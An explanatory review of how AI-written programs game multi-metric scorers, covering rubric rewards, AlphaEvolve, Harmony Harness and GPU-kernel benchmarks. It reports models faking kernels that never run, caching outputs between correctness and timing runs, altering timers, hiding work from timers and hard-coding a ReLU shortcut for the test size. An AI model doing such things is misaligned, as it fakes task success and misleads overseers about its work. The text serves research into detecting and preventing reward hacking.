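Open-ended tasks such as giving advice often have no reference answer to use as a gate. Developers may instead write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and have a language model check each criterion. They usually combine the results into a single reward, so a rubric can resemble a weighted sum of many metrics.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways that rubric-based rewards fail. The judge used in training may decide that an answer meets a criterion when better judges disagree, or the rubric may omit something important, so that an answer meets the criteria but is worse overall. The paper tested for both with a panel of three strong judges from different model families.

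Using stronger judges in training greatly reduced false passes but did not eliminate them or make up for gaps in the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. This fits the theory of incomplete objectives.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some tricks familiar from learned judges, including flattery, self-praise and excessive length. The same judge may score every criterion, so its errors can affect all of them, however many there are.

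*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing some criteria at random at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a fixed template. This resembles Manheim's suggestion of random weights and has a similar weakness. If the score is a plain average of the criteria, removing some at random leaves the expected score unchanged, so a trick that satisfies most of them still gets a high score on average. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. This addresses missing criteria more directly, but only if the repair process finds what is missing.

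### Metrics that a model has mastered

A metric can look useless after a model has learned to do well on it. In the GSM8K experiment, Cieślak and Łubiński used a separate model to check the format of answers. This checker scored a fully successful answer above a failed one 92% of the time before training, but only 51% of the time afterward, about the same as guessing.

The checker still judged format as well as it had before. Before training, only 16% of failed answers had the right format, so checking the format identified most failures. After training, 96% of failed answers had the right format and failed for another reason. When Cieślak and Łubiński compared successful answers only with those that had the wrong format, the checker still ranked the successful answer higher more than 99% of the time.

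A team that judged the checker by the overall figure might remove it or retrain it on recent answers, which contain few examples of bad formatting. In a separate study with electrocardiogram data, this kind of retraining made a checker worse at its task and led to more violations of the rule it was meant to enforce. Keeping examples of the original failures in the training data prevented the damage. Testing a metric in a scorer with several metrics likewise requires candidates that fail that metric's condition, including old ones that the search no longer produces.

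## Program search with several objectives

In a program search, the metrics determine both which program wins and which earlier programs the model sees as examples. Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve, its system for such searches. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that customers write the scorer and run it on their own computers. How well a search resists gaming therefore depends largely on the customer.

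### How AlphaEvolve uses several metrics

An AlphaEvolve scorer can return several named scores, such as 0.95 for accuracy and −120 for delay in milliseconds. Higher is always better, so the scorer puts a minus sign in front of anything the user wants to reduce. According to Google Cloud, named scores affect the search in three ways:

- The database keeps the best program for each metric, even if that program does badly on the others. The technique is a version of an older algorithm called MAP-Elites.
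- The system tracks the Pareto front across all the metrics.
- When it picks parents for the next candidates, it samples programs that do well on different metrics. Users can also let it draw parents directly from the front.

One headline score still drives the progress that the system reports.

Some users want to see the trade-off between objectives. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that model strategic behaviour, with predictive performance and interpretability as the two objectives. The search produced a Pareto front, which lets researchers decide how much predictive performance to give up for a program they can understand.

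Keeping the best program for each metric can also preserve an exploit. A program that fakes the best memory score stays in the pool no matter how low its combined score is, and it can appear as an example in later prompts. A gate prevents this only if the exploit fails the gate.

### Better search and resistance to gaming

Novikov and colleagues report that optimising several metrics often improves the result on the one metric users care about. They suggest that programs that excel on different metrics tend to have different structures, so including them in prompts may lead the model to propose more varied ideas.

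This claim is about finding better programs, and Novikov and colleagues don't claim that extra metrics make a scorer harder to game. An extra metric can help the search by adding variety even if it exposes no exploits, and one that does expose exploits may not add variety. Their main experiments, which removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, also didn't test whether extra metrics lead to better programs. They tested the evolutionary search, the context in prompts, the automatic improvement of prompts, the editing of whole files and the use of larger models, but not the number of metrics.

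AlphaEvolve's successes inside Google relied on other protections. When it wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, the rule could only rank machines that the existing scheduler had found able to run the job. When it sped up a matrix multiplication routine, it could change how the routine divided the work but not the arithmetic. Google also reserved half of the input sizes for a final test. When it rewrote low-level code for a third task, the scorer compared each candidate's output with the original program's on random inputs, and human experts checked the final version.

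A fourth task was to reduce both the area and the power consumption of a chip circuit. Even with these two objectives, the new circuit had to pass separate verification that it still worked. These cases support using gates, held-out tests and limits on what the search may edit, but they provide little evidence on whether a second objective prevents gaming.

### Google's advice to developers

As of July 2026, Google Cloud's guidance relies mainly on the correctness gate, which it calls the primary defence against gaming, but other parts are less strict. For correctness tests, Google Cloud recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four of five tests gets 0.8, which gives the search a signal that the program is close to correct. It suggests treating even hard constraints as penalties that grow with the size of the violation. Yet Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that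 AlphaEvolve may find programs that score higher by ignoring a penalty, and advises making the penalty much larger.

It can be hard to know how large a penalty is enough. Suppose the score is a program's speed, relative to the original, minus w times the share of tests it fails. A program that passes every test at the original speed scores 1. A program that fails one test in five but runs three times as fast scores 3 − 0.2w, so it wins unless w is at least 10. If skipping the work makes it 50 times as fast, w has to be at least 245. A search could use partial credit to guide its choice of parents and still require the final winner to pass every test.

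For secondary metrics, Google Cloud describes a safer formula. In a program that plays a game, the score could be

matches won + w × (points scored / points possible),

with w below 1. The second term can never reach 1, even for a perfect points total, so one more win always outranks any number of extra points. This works because wins come in whole numbers. If the main metric were accuracy, which can differ by 0.001 between two programs, the second term could easily outweigh it.

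Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* also reports that giving AlphaEvolve a separate score for each of five benchmarks can lead to overfitting on some of them, while giving it only the total led to better generalisation to new benchmarks.

The winner's curse is a likely explanation. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good and each benchmark score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best score on any one benchmark will overstate quality by about 16 points on average. The best average over all five benchmarks will overstate it by only about 7, because independent errors partly cancel. A search that keeps the best program for each benchmark therefore uses five programs as parents because of their random errors. Benchmarks that measure the same quality seem more useful added together, while speed and memory use can reasonably stay separate.

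Google Cloud gives no data for any of this advice. It does not name the five benchmarks or say how large the difference was, so the advice is best read as developers' experience.

Google Cloud also recommends several safeguards that are not metrics for the search to maximise. Users can run a program twice on the same input to see whether the output changes, look for suspiciously short running times, and keep the scoring code in a file that the model cannot see. After the search, they can test the winning programs on held-out data.

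### Why the Pareto front fills up

Google Cloud's limit of three to five metrics reflects how quickly a Pareto front grows as metrics are added. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) studies this growth by treating each candidate as a random point and each metric as a dimension. With each added metric, a candidate is less likely to be worse than some other candidate on every metric, so more candidates stay on the front.

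With two metrics, the front among 1,000 random candidates has an expected size of about 7. If the candidates are ranked by the first metric, best first, the one in tenth place is undominated only if it beats all nine above it on the second metric, which has a one in ten chance. The expected size is the sum of these chances over every place, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000. With three metrics, the candidate in tenth place has to be undominated on the other two metrics among the top ten, and adding the chances for every place gives about 29.

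| Independent metrics | Undominated candidates out of 1,000 (approximate average) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 7 | 400 |
| 10 | 765 |

These candidates are random, so none of them belongs on the front on merit. With two metrics, fewer than 1% of them are on it, but with ten, more than three quarters are. Adding a fifth metric of pure noise would roughly double the front, from 76 candidates to 157. Google Cloud warns that a search with too many metrics spends most of its time on parents that excel at something trivial or noisy.

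The number of undominated candidates depends on how the metrics are related. It is smaller when the metrics tend to rise together, but if two metrics are exact opposites, every candidate is undominated. Three to five metrics is therefore a rule of thumb, and even five may leave too many candidates for a person to choose among. Someone then has to rank the 157 candidates by a single score, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

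### Three objectives measured on the same data

*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) shows that a Pareto front can also fill up with lucky programs with only three metrics. The search wrote programs that order the hotels in Expedia's search results, and scored them on relevance, bookings and revenue. The database kept a Pareto front and used a combined score only to break ties.

In the first set of runs, the language model could change only the formula that defined the ranking system's training goal. Scores rose steadily during the search. Patel and Patel then tested the chosen programs on about 60,000 held-out queries. The gain in relevance was at most 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best program beat its starting point by 0.0002, which could easily be chance. A random search with the same budget did at least as well.

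The scores used for selection were too noisy. Relevance scores had a margin of error of 0.007 to 0.009, while most individual changes to the formula had a true effect below 0.005. The other two metrics were even noisier. All three were measured on the same 1,600 or so searches, so a program that happened to suit those searches could score well on several metrics at once. When Patel and Patel used 6,000 searches instead, the noise halved and the gain on held-out data tripled. No other change they tried measurably affected that gain.

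In the second set of runs, the model could also change the data features and model types. The three metrics were the same, but about 70% of the gains survived. The best run beat a carefully tuned standard system by 0.0057 on relevance and 0.0056 on bookings, with no reliable difference in revenue. Some of the changes available in this larger set had effects that exceeded the noise.

Patel and Patel recommend checking for such effects before running a search. They built one candidate by hand from published ideas and required its gain to be at least 2.5 times the noise. Their evidence comes from one dataset and a few runs, and the failures were random errors rather than tricks that looked deliberate. But a second or third metric gives little protection against either kind of failure if every metric uses the same small sample.

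### Functionality and security in Harmony Harness

A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it edit files, run programs and check its work. That software, including the instructions it gives the model, is called the harness. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) used a search to improve harnesses on two objectives. The agent's code should pass its functional tests and withstand a set of test attacks.

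Most of their experiments used SecRepoBench, in which an agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The search used 30 tasks. Another 30 tasks involved similar types of crash, and a further 30 involved types absent from the search tasks. Neither of these held-out sets was used to choose a harness.

### Why 80% on each objective guarantees only 60% on both

The two objectives are separate pass rates, but a user needs code that is both functional and secure. Suppose an agent's code works on 80 tasks out of 100 and is secure on 80. The code is both functional and secure on 80 tasks if the two kinds of failure fall on the same 20 tasks, but on only 60 if they never overlap. If the failures are unrelated, the expected number is 64.

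If the pass rates on two objectives are a and b, the rate of passing both is at least the larger of 0 and a + b − 1, and at most the smaller of a and b. The guaranteed minimum falls quickly as objectives are added. With an 80% pass rate on each objective, it is 40% for three objectives and 0% for five. Guaranteeing that 80% pass all five requires an average pass rate of 96%.

When Yu and colleagues ran a search that considered only security, the share of tasks with secure code rose from 56.7% to 66.7%, but the share with code that was both secure and functional stayed at 46.7%. The search had gained security on tasks that the agent failed to solve. This kind of gain can be easy to achieve, because a program that rejects every request is hard to attack.

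A scorer can close the gap by counting a task only if the code passes both tests. Yu and colleagues report this joint rate but search on the separate rates, because the model that edits the harness can use them to see which property failed. A scorer could also rank candidates by the joint rate and supply the separate rates as feedback.

### The worst-shortfall rule

A weighted sum lets a gain in functionality pay for a loss in security. Yu and colleagues instead judge a harness by the objective on which it falls furthest short. For each objective j, let zⱼ be the best rate that any harness has reached so far, fⱼ the rate of the harness under consideration, and wⱼ the weight. The harness's score is the largest value of

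wⱼ × (zⱼ − fⱼ),

and lower is better. This is known as the Tchebycheff rule, and it is a relative of the minimum. If the weights are equal and both targets are 100%, it picks the harness with the highest lower rate.

In a hypothetical example, the best rates so far are 80% for functionality and 90% for security, and the search compares two harnesses:

| Harness | Functionality | Security | Average | Worst shortfall, equal weights | Worst shortfall, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
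|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 75 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 72% | 76% | 74 | 7 | 6.4 |

A has the higher average, but the worst-shortfall rule with equal weights ranks B higher because A is 20 points short on security. If functionality has a weight of 0.8, the rule ranks A higher. The search uses several sets of weights at once and keeps the best harness for each. A new harness can replace at most two of those kept, so one successful harness cannot replace the whole population.

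This rule prevents one good score from hiding a bad one, but it assumes that both scores are accurate. A harness that fakes both has no shortfall. Faking one can also change which honest harness wins, because the targets depend on the best scores so far. Suppose a third honest harness, C, scores 65% for functionality and 80% for security. With equal weights, its worst shortfall is 7.5, so it loses narrowly to B. Then an exploit scores 100% for security and 50% for functionality. The exploit loses, with a shortfall of 15, but it raises the security target to 100%. B's shortfall is now 12 and C's is 10, so C beats B.

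### How much the rule contributed

Yu and colleagues compared several ways to combine the objectives. The table shows results on the 30 search tasks, averaged over three runs. One task is worth 3.3 points.

| Search | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Functionality only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| One objective, then the other | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
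| Hard threshold on one objective | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Worst shortfall (full system) | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

Searching on both objectives clearly beat searching on functionality alone. The hard threshold did little for security, as the theory of gates predicts. Yu and colleagues attribute this to further improvement earning no reward once the search meets the threshold.

The full system's lead over the weighted sum is harder to interpret. The full system has two other features, one that separates general improvements to the harness from benchmark-specific ones and one that plans a different sequence of steps for each task. The weighted sum reached 70.0% with the same two features, so the worst-shortfall rule added 6.7 points in that comparison, or about two tasks. Without those features, the worst-shortfall rule reached only 63.3%. Yu and colleagues conclude that their margin does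 not come from the aggregation rule alone.

The two objectives also conflicted very little. In a run that used the worst-shortfall rule without the other features, the Pareto front held two harnesses in the first two generations and only one in the third, which was the best on both objectives. The experiment therefore cannot show how the rule performs when improving security greatly reduces functionality, and Yu and colleagues call this the most important thing to test next.

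Yu and colleagues' measurements offer little support for the idea that different objectives bring useful variety. Across 465 pairs of harnesses from their experiments on a second benchmark, the correlation between how much the code differed and how much the scores differed was 0.03. They attribute the low correlation to crude measures of difference between programs, which count a reworded instruction as a large change. Harnesses are much bigger than most programs that AlphaEvolve writes, so the explanation in the AlphaEvolve paper could still hold for smaller programs.

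### Gains that disappeared on new tasks

High scores on the search tasks did not reliably predict performance on other tasks. Yu and colleagues ran two existing systems for comparison. Meta-Harness summarises an agent's failures and rewrites the whole harness, and the Darwin Gödel Machine searches for better versions of an agent's code. The table shows the share of tasks where the code was both functional and secure.

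| System | Search tasks | Held-out, familiar crash types | Held-out, new crash types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 46.7% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Meta-Harness, functionality only | 56.7% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Meta-Harness, both objectives | 53.3% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, both in one reward | 60.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised security by 20 points on the search tasks but did not raise it on the new crash types, where its joint rate fell below the original harness's. Yu and colleagues found that it had repeatedly written assumptions about the search tasks' bugs into the harness. One version assumed that every task involved reading past the end of a block of memory while decoding text. Because both metrics used the same 30 tasks, this assumption could raise functionality and security together. Adding security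 to the reward did not remove this shared error.

Harmony Harness kept more of its gains. Its security score of 93.3% on the search tasks proves little, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because a search that had memorised those tasks could score the same. The joint rates of 86.7% and 66.7% on held-out tasks are much better evidence. After a search on SecRepoBench, the harness also improved results on BaxBench, a benchmark not used in that search, where agents write complete web applications. It reached a joint rate of 57.1%, compared with 42.9% for the original harness and 39.3% for Meta-Harness.

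But these comparisons do not show that using two metrics caused the better transfer, since Meta-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine also used both. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the two metrics and the budget fixed and varied what the search could edit. The original harness had an average joint rate of 43.3% on the held-out tasks. Rewriting the whole harness at once lowered this to 35.0%, while editing its parts separately raised it to 58.3%. Adding a planning step for each task raised it further, to 76.7%.

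Harmony Harness also has a step that looks for task-specific facts in the general part of the harness and deletes or moves them. A language model then reviews each edit for signs that it fits only the search tasks. Yu and colleagues do not show this reviewer the failures that prompted the edit, because a reviewer that sees a real failure can justify almost any change that fixes it.

### Perfect scores with insecure code

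One variant of the system scored 100% on functionality, security and joint success on the 30 search tasks, but when Yu and colleagues examined what the winning harness had done, they found that its code was not secure. The variant passed the tests even though both functionality and security were measured by running the code, not by having a language model judge it.

This result does not prove that a second metric fails to prevent gaming, because the variant differed from the usual setup in two ways. The model that edited the harness could read the grader's raw error output, which may have revealed enough about the test attacks for the model to block only those attacks. The search also accepted any new harness whose functional pass rate did not fall, whatever its security score, so it was not really a search on two objectives.

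Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to using scores from the same tasks that the search was trying to improve. Using those scores was probably necessary for the failure, but the main system also chose harnesses by their scores on the search tasks and still did well on held-out ones. The raw error output, the acceptance rule or both could explain the difference. An experiment that kept both fixed and changed only the number of metrics would separate these explanations.

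Adding metrics does not help if a search can rewrite the files that compute them, so Yu and colleagues restore those files after every edit and run each evaluation in isolation.

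## Audits of GPU-kernel scorers that check correctness and speed

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs a calculation, such as multiplying two large matrices, in parallel on a graphics processor. Kernels largely determine how fast AI models run, and few engineers can write good ones, so several groups now train language models or use program search to write them.

Scorers in this field have long measured both correctness and speed. Each task includes a reference program, usually in PyTorch, a common software library for AI. The scorer runs the candidate and the reference on the same random inputs and checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance. If they do, it times both and reports how many times faster the candidate is. Any exploit that scores well has therefore passed two metrics for different qualities, which makes the field a good place to study how much a second metric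 helps.

### Kernels written for show

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, trained a model with a typical reward of this kind:

R = C + C × speedup.

C is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise, and the speedup counts only up to 3. A correct kernel that matches the reference's speed earns 2, and no kernel can earn more than 4, so the cap limits what a timing trick can gain. The cap doesn't stop a model from earning reward without writing a useful kernel. In one example, a model wrote a kernel, never called it, and skipped the real calculation whenever the program was in its default mode, which made the program look faster. An earlier model, AutoTriton, earned nothing in training for programs without a kernel, but about 10% of the programs it wrote for single-operation tasks still contained exploits.

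*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six tricks of this sort observed under a similar reward. In all of them, PyTorch does the actual computation, while the new kernel copies the finished answer, adds zero to it, produces a result that nothing uses, or never runs. Both metrics are accurate in these cases, since the output is correct and the measured time is real, but neither measures whether the new kernel does the computation.

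The reward formula helps explain the appeal of faking a kernel. A correct kernel receives the logistic function of 1 + speedup − 1.8, which approaches 1 as the speedup grows. A fake that runs as fast as the baseline scores 0.55, a genuine kernel that is twice as fast scores 0.77, and a broken one scores 0. Attempting the twice-as-fast kernel therefore gives a higher average reward than faking only if it works at least 72% of the time. Before this training, GPT-5 wrote correct kernels on 43.7% of the test problems.

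Both groups responded by adding checks. Tehrani and colleagues trace the code to confirm that the main program refers to a kernel, then have a language model look for other tricks. Liu and colleagues record which kernels run and reject a program if none does. Recording catches a program whose kernel never runs because it depends on a condition that is never true, which tracing alone would miss. Neither tracing nor recording catches a kernel that runs but only copies a finished answer.

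### What 589 rejected submissions had fooled

NVIDIA has published counts of such exploits by type. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) gave a group of AI agents 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. The agents worked in rounds and could build on valid solutions from earlier rounds. Automatic checks during each run and a language model that read the code together rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total) as exploits. The four most common types account for 560 of them.

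| Exploit | Share of all submissions | How it works | What it fools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 6.4% | Calculates with less precise numbers than the task requires, then converts the result back | The correctness check (the extra speed is real) |
| Altered timing functions | 3.3% | Replaces the code that reports how long the kernel took | The timer |
| Hidden work | 2.5% | Runs the calculation in a separate queue that the timer does not cover | The timer |
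| Cached outputs | 1.6% | Saves the answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing | The timing test, which measures a run that does no calculation |

Most of these exploits cheated on one metric and met the other legitimately. A kernel can do the whole calculation correctly while some of its work goes untimed, and a kernel with lower precision really is faster. The argument that the chances of passing several checks multiply works when the checks cover the same quality, because an exploit then has to get past all of them. When each check covers a different quality, a candidate can meet most of them legitimately and cheat only on the weakest. Adding a speed test to a correctness test left the correctness test's flaws in place and gave the agents a timer to exploit.

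The count in the largest category also depends on the designers' rule for lower precision, and a looser rule would have made it smaller. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the result meets a tight tolerance and has the required number format, because some problems don't need full precision. The totals include only exploits that the checks caught.

The benchmark has one safeguard that doesn't depend on the candidate's behaviour. For each problem, Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time the hardware could possibly need, given how much arithmetic the task involves and how much data it has to move. If L is this limit, B the time of a good existing solution and T the candidate's time, the score is

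1 / (1 + (T − L)/(B − L)).

If the calculated limit is 50 microseconds and an existing solution takes 100, a kernel scores 0.5 for matching the existing solution and 1 for reaching the limit. A time below 50 microseconds triggers an inspection, which exposes crude timing tricks, but a kernel that faked a time of 60 microseconds would score 0.83 without being inspected. A legitimate kernel can also beat the limit, because the calculation uses the size of the data and not its values, so it doesn't account for some mathematical shortcuts.

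### Different behaviour in each test

A kernel that caches its output can defeat a scorer that checks correctness first and speed second. It does the calculation and stores the answer during the correctness test, then returns the stored answer during the speed test, so it never has to be correct and fast in the same run. The theory of successive tests describes a similar case, in which an applicant meets each requirement in turn but never all of them at once.

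Lin and colleagues found several versions of this trick. Some kernels returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the scorer compared it with the right answer, so the timer recorded almost no time. Others stopped calculating after their first successful check. In one case, the first pass produced the correct output, but a recording feature of the GPU software captured an empty sequence of steps, so the replays during timing did no work.

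The defences make it harder for a kernel to distinguish the correctness test from the speed test. The scorer repeats the correctness check with new random inputs. It also gives each timed run a fresh copy of the data at a different memory location, because some kernels had used the location to detect a repeated input. A scorer could also check the outputs of the timed runs, so that correctness and speed are measured on the same run.

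Running the reference program before the candidate kernel can also leak the answer. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, guard against an exploit that earlier researchers had found, in which a kernel reserves memory for its output and writes nothing there. If the reference program has just released that memory, it may already contain the right answer. Their scorer keeps the reference output in memory until the check is over, so the candidate can't be given the same memory. It also restores the GPU's numerical settings before timing the reference. Speedup is the ratio of the reference's running time to the candidate's, so a candidate that changed those settings could raise its score by slowing the reference down.

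### A ReLU kernel that returned its input

Some kernels exploit the test data instead of the measuring code. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 problems. The problems are 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete AI models (Level 3). Seven language models each wrote five kernels per problem, and the fastest correct one counted.

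One Level 1 problem in KernelBench asks for a faster ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it was a table of exactly 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, the size used in the test. For any other size, it ran a proper ReLU. The kernel passed the correctness check and scored a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark.

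Calculating the hardware limit would have shown that this result was not genuine. The table takes up about 6.4 gigabytes, and a kernel that does the full computation has to read it and write a new one. That takes at least 2.7 milliseconds at the GPU's maximum rate of 4.8 terabytes per second. A genuine 374-fold speedup would mean that PyTorch takes about a second to do one of the simplest operations in AI.

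Zhang and colleagues instead added correctness tests. Each kernel must now give the right output on the original numbers and on the same numbers multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. The ReLU kernel fails the last test because it returns negative numbers where the answer should be zero.

The choice of test mattered more than the number of tests. Multiplying positive numbers by 3 or 0.01 leaves them positive, so the ReLU kernel passes both tests. Changing the size of the table would not have caught it either, because the kernel switches to correct code for other sizes. Across the benchmark, reversing the signs caught the most failures, and only about 30% of those also showed up in the tests with larger or smaller numbers. The four tests measure the same quality but miss different failures, which is the kind of independence the statistical theory requires.

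### Separating the hidden tests from the baseline

Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average (geometric mean). Under the new rules, they were 0.88 times as fast, and none of the seven models beat PyTorch on average at any level. Zhang and colleagues made a second change at the same time, so the hidden tests may not account for the whole drop.

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have special units that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. PyTorch uses them for standard 32-bit numbers only if the user turns on a setting, and the original benchmark left it off. A kernel that used these units therefore looked fast even if it did nothing else well. Zhang and colleagues turned the setting on for the baseline, which removed the reward for this modest reduction in precision. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, treat some reductions in precision as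 exploits.

The effects of the two changes differ by level:

- On single operations, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline then lowered it to 0.90.
- On chains of operations, the faster baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88. Adding the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85.

The faster baseline caused most of the drop in scores, especially where matrix multiplication takes up most of the running time. The hidden tests mattered most for simple operations, where skipping the computation is easiest. A single exploit can noticeably distort the average score. Replacing the ReLU kernel with a legitimate one that matched PyTorch's speed would lower the mean over 100 problems by about 6%, which is more than a third of the drop that the hidden tests caused on single operations.

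Counting problems instead of averaging speeds gives a similar result. The faster baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 of the 250 problems. On 35 problems, 26 of them single operations, at least one kernel that had passed the standard test failed the hidden tests. Some of these failures were ordinary mistakes. For example, one GPT-5.5 kernel failed because it calculated a variance with a formula that loses accuracy when the numbers are large or very small.

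Making the original correctness test stricter would not have had the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues made the tolerance ten times tighter, GPT-5.5 solved 83% of the single-operation problems instead of 99%, largely because legitimate kernels add numbers in a different order from PyTorch and get slightly different rounding errors. Its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25, which a team looking only at speed would have taken as a sign that the model had improved. The average rose because it covers only solved problems, and the tighter tolerance had removed many of the slow kernels.

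### When zero is the right answer

No correctness test can catch a shortcut that gives the correct answer for every input. In three KernelBench problems, the operations cancel out and the result is always zero. One of them takes the largest number in each row and then subtracts the average of that single number, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5 found the shortcut in all three and returned zeros, for speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. Its Level 2 average was 0.85 without these problems and would have been about 0.98 with them.

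Zhang et al. and Tam et al. both removed the three problems. Tam et al. also dropped eight problems in which algebra eliminates most of the calculation, because the score would mainly reflect whether the model had found the simplification. Zhang et al. kept all eight. On three of them, the best kernels were more than ten times as fast as PyTorch, but Zhang et al. counted this as real computation because the output still depends on the input. Another metric would not have resolved this disagreement about whether such shortcuts belong in a test of kernel writing.

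### Why a memory metric seldom exposes skipped work

Zhang and colleagues also measured each kernel's peak memory use. This would not have exposed the ReLU kernel, although people often propose extra metrics like it as a defence. A kernel that computes ReLU needs about 12.9 gigabytes to hold the input and the output, while one that returns its input needs only half of that. In a weighted sum of speed and memory, the exploit would have scored better on both metrics.

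The fake ReLU's numbers would not have looked suspicious either, because an honest kernel scored almost the same on the memory metric. GPT-5.5 wrote that kernel for another operation, GELU, and combined seven steps into one. It ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch, used 0.48 times as much memory and passed all four correctness tests.

These cases suggest that programs that skip work tend to score better on both speed and memory, because work takes time and usually needs space for intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly. Although speed and memory measure different qualities, skipping work makes both scores misleadingly good. A second correctness test is more useful against this kind of exploit than a memory metric, because it can reveal that the work is missing.

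One exception to the pattern is a kernel that hides its work from the timer. It still does the calculation, so its memory use should stay about the same. Another exception is a kernel that stores answers for later, which may use a little more memory. A memory metric might give a faint warning of this, but it is not unusual for a kernel to use slightly more memory than PyTorch.

Memory metrics are more useful for judging honest kernels. GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of single operations and 64% of chains, but on only 36% of complete AI models. Overall, 28% of its correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues point out that a kernel with twice the speed and three times the memory could make a real system run out of memory. A scorer that measured only correctness and speed would rank such a kernel highly without being gamed.

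Using more memory doesn't always make a program faster. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a program that stored a network's weights in a rearranged form to avoid rearranging them during each run. It used 1.81 times the memory and ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed, because PyTorch already handled the rearrangement efficiently. The speed metric was enough to reject that program.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the memory figures for kernels that had passed the original correctness test, but not necessarily the hidden tests, so exploits like the ReLU kernel may have made the models' memory use look better than it was.

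### Exploits that survived the hidden tests

After both changes, 453 kernels still ran faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the code of each one. The judges could label a kernel as legitimate, as an exploit that improved speed, memory or both, or as uncertain. Both flagged the same six kernels. The researchers decided that two of these were normal GPU programming, since they had only fixed the length of a loop to suit the stated problem size. That left four genuine exploits, or 0.9%:

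- A kernel for a loss function matched its labels to the rows of a table instead of the columns. The final answer was an average over about a billion random entries, so the mistake barely changed it. The kernel was 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch.
- A kernel for summarising image features replaced a calculated scaling factor with a constant that happened to be right for the test data.
- A program for a recurrent network started from zeros instead of random values. After 512 steps the difference had almost disappeared. The gain in speed was only about 2%.
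- A kernel that multiplied a long row of numbers, keeping every intermediate product, stopped as soon as the product reached zero. It was 4.3 times as fast.

The last case is debatable. Once a running product is zero, it stays zero unless a later entry is infinite or invalid, so the kernel is correct for ordinary data. But the test data distort its speed. When the numbers lie between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for the computer to represent after about 150 of the 32,768 steps, so it rounds to zero and the kernel can skip the rest. This shortcut would save no time on data whose product never reaches zero.

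The labels fit the pattern of shared errors. Neither judge described any of the six kernels as improving memory use alone. For two of the four kernels the researchers counted as exploits, one judge said the same shortcut had saved both time and memory.

The true number of exploits may be higher than four. Another 42 kernels were flagged by only one of the two judges. GPT-5.5 flagged 34 of these, mostly over rare edge cases. Claude flagged the other eight, which used incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the tolerance. Counting those eight would raise the total to 12, or 2.6%. Two language models can also miss the same problem, as Kohli's panel of nine judges did.

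Zhang and colleagues then removed the test data and exact sizes from the prompts for the four problems and asked for new kernels. None of the new versions contained the original exploit. Hiding the test details takes little effort, but this trial was small and allowed only one attempt at each answer. A program search gets a score after every attempt, and those scores could gradually reveal what the tests cover. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar risk when models are told which hidden tests they failed.

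### Scoring kernels inside a full framework

Scorers can test a kernel more thoroughly by running it in the software that will use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 31 tasks built from kernel changes that the developers of PyTorch and two systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, had already accepted. A new kernel has to pass three checks. It must do as well on the unit tests as the developers' own version, not lower the accuracy of an AI model that uses it, and not noticeably slow the model's responses.

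Averaged over five model configurations, 43.2% of attempts passed every unit test, but only 18.7% passed all three gates. More than half of the kernels that passed their unit tests made the full system less accurate or slower. One kernel, for example, added numbers in a different order and rounded them differently. The errors were small enough to pass the unit tests, but they built up over many layers and thousands of generated words until the model did worse on school mathematics problems. Model accuracy thus served as a second test of correctness that found faults the unit tests had missed.

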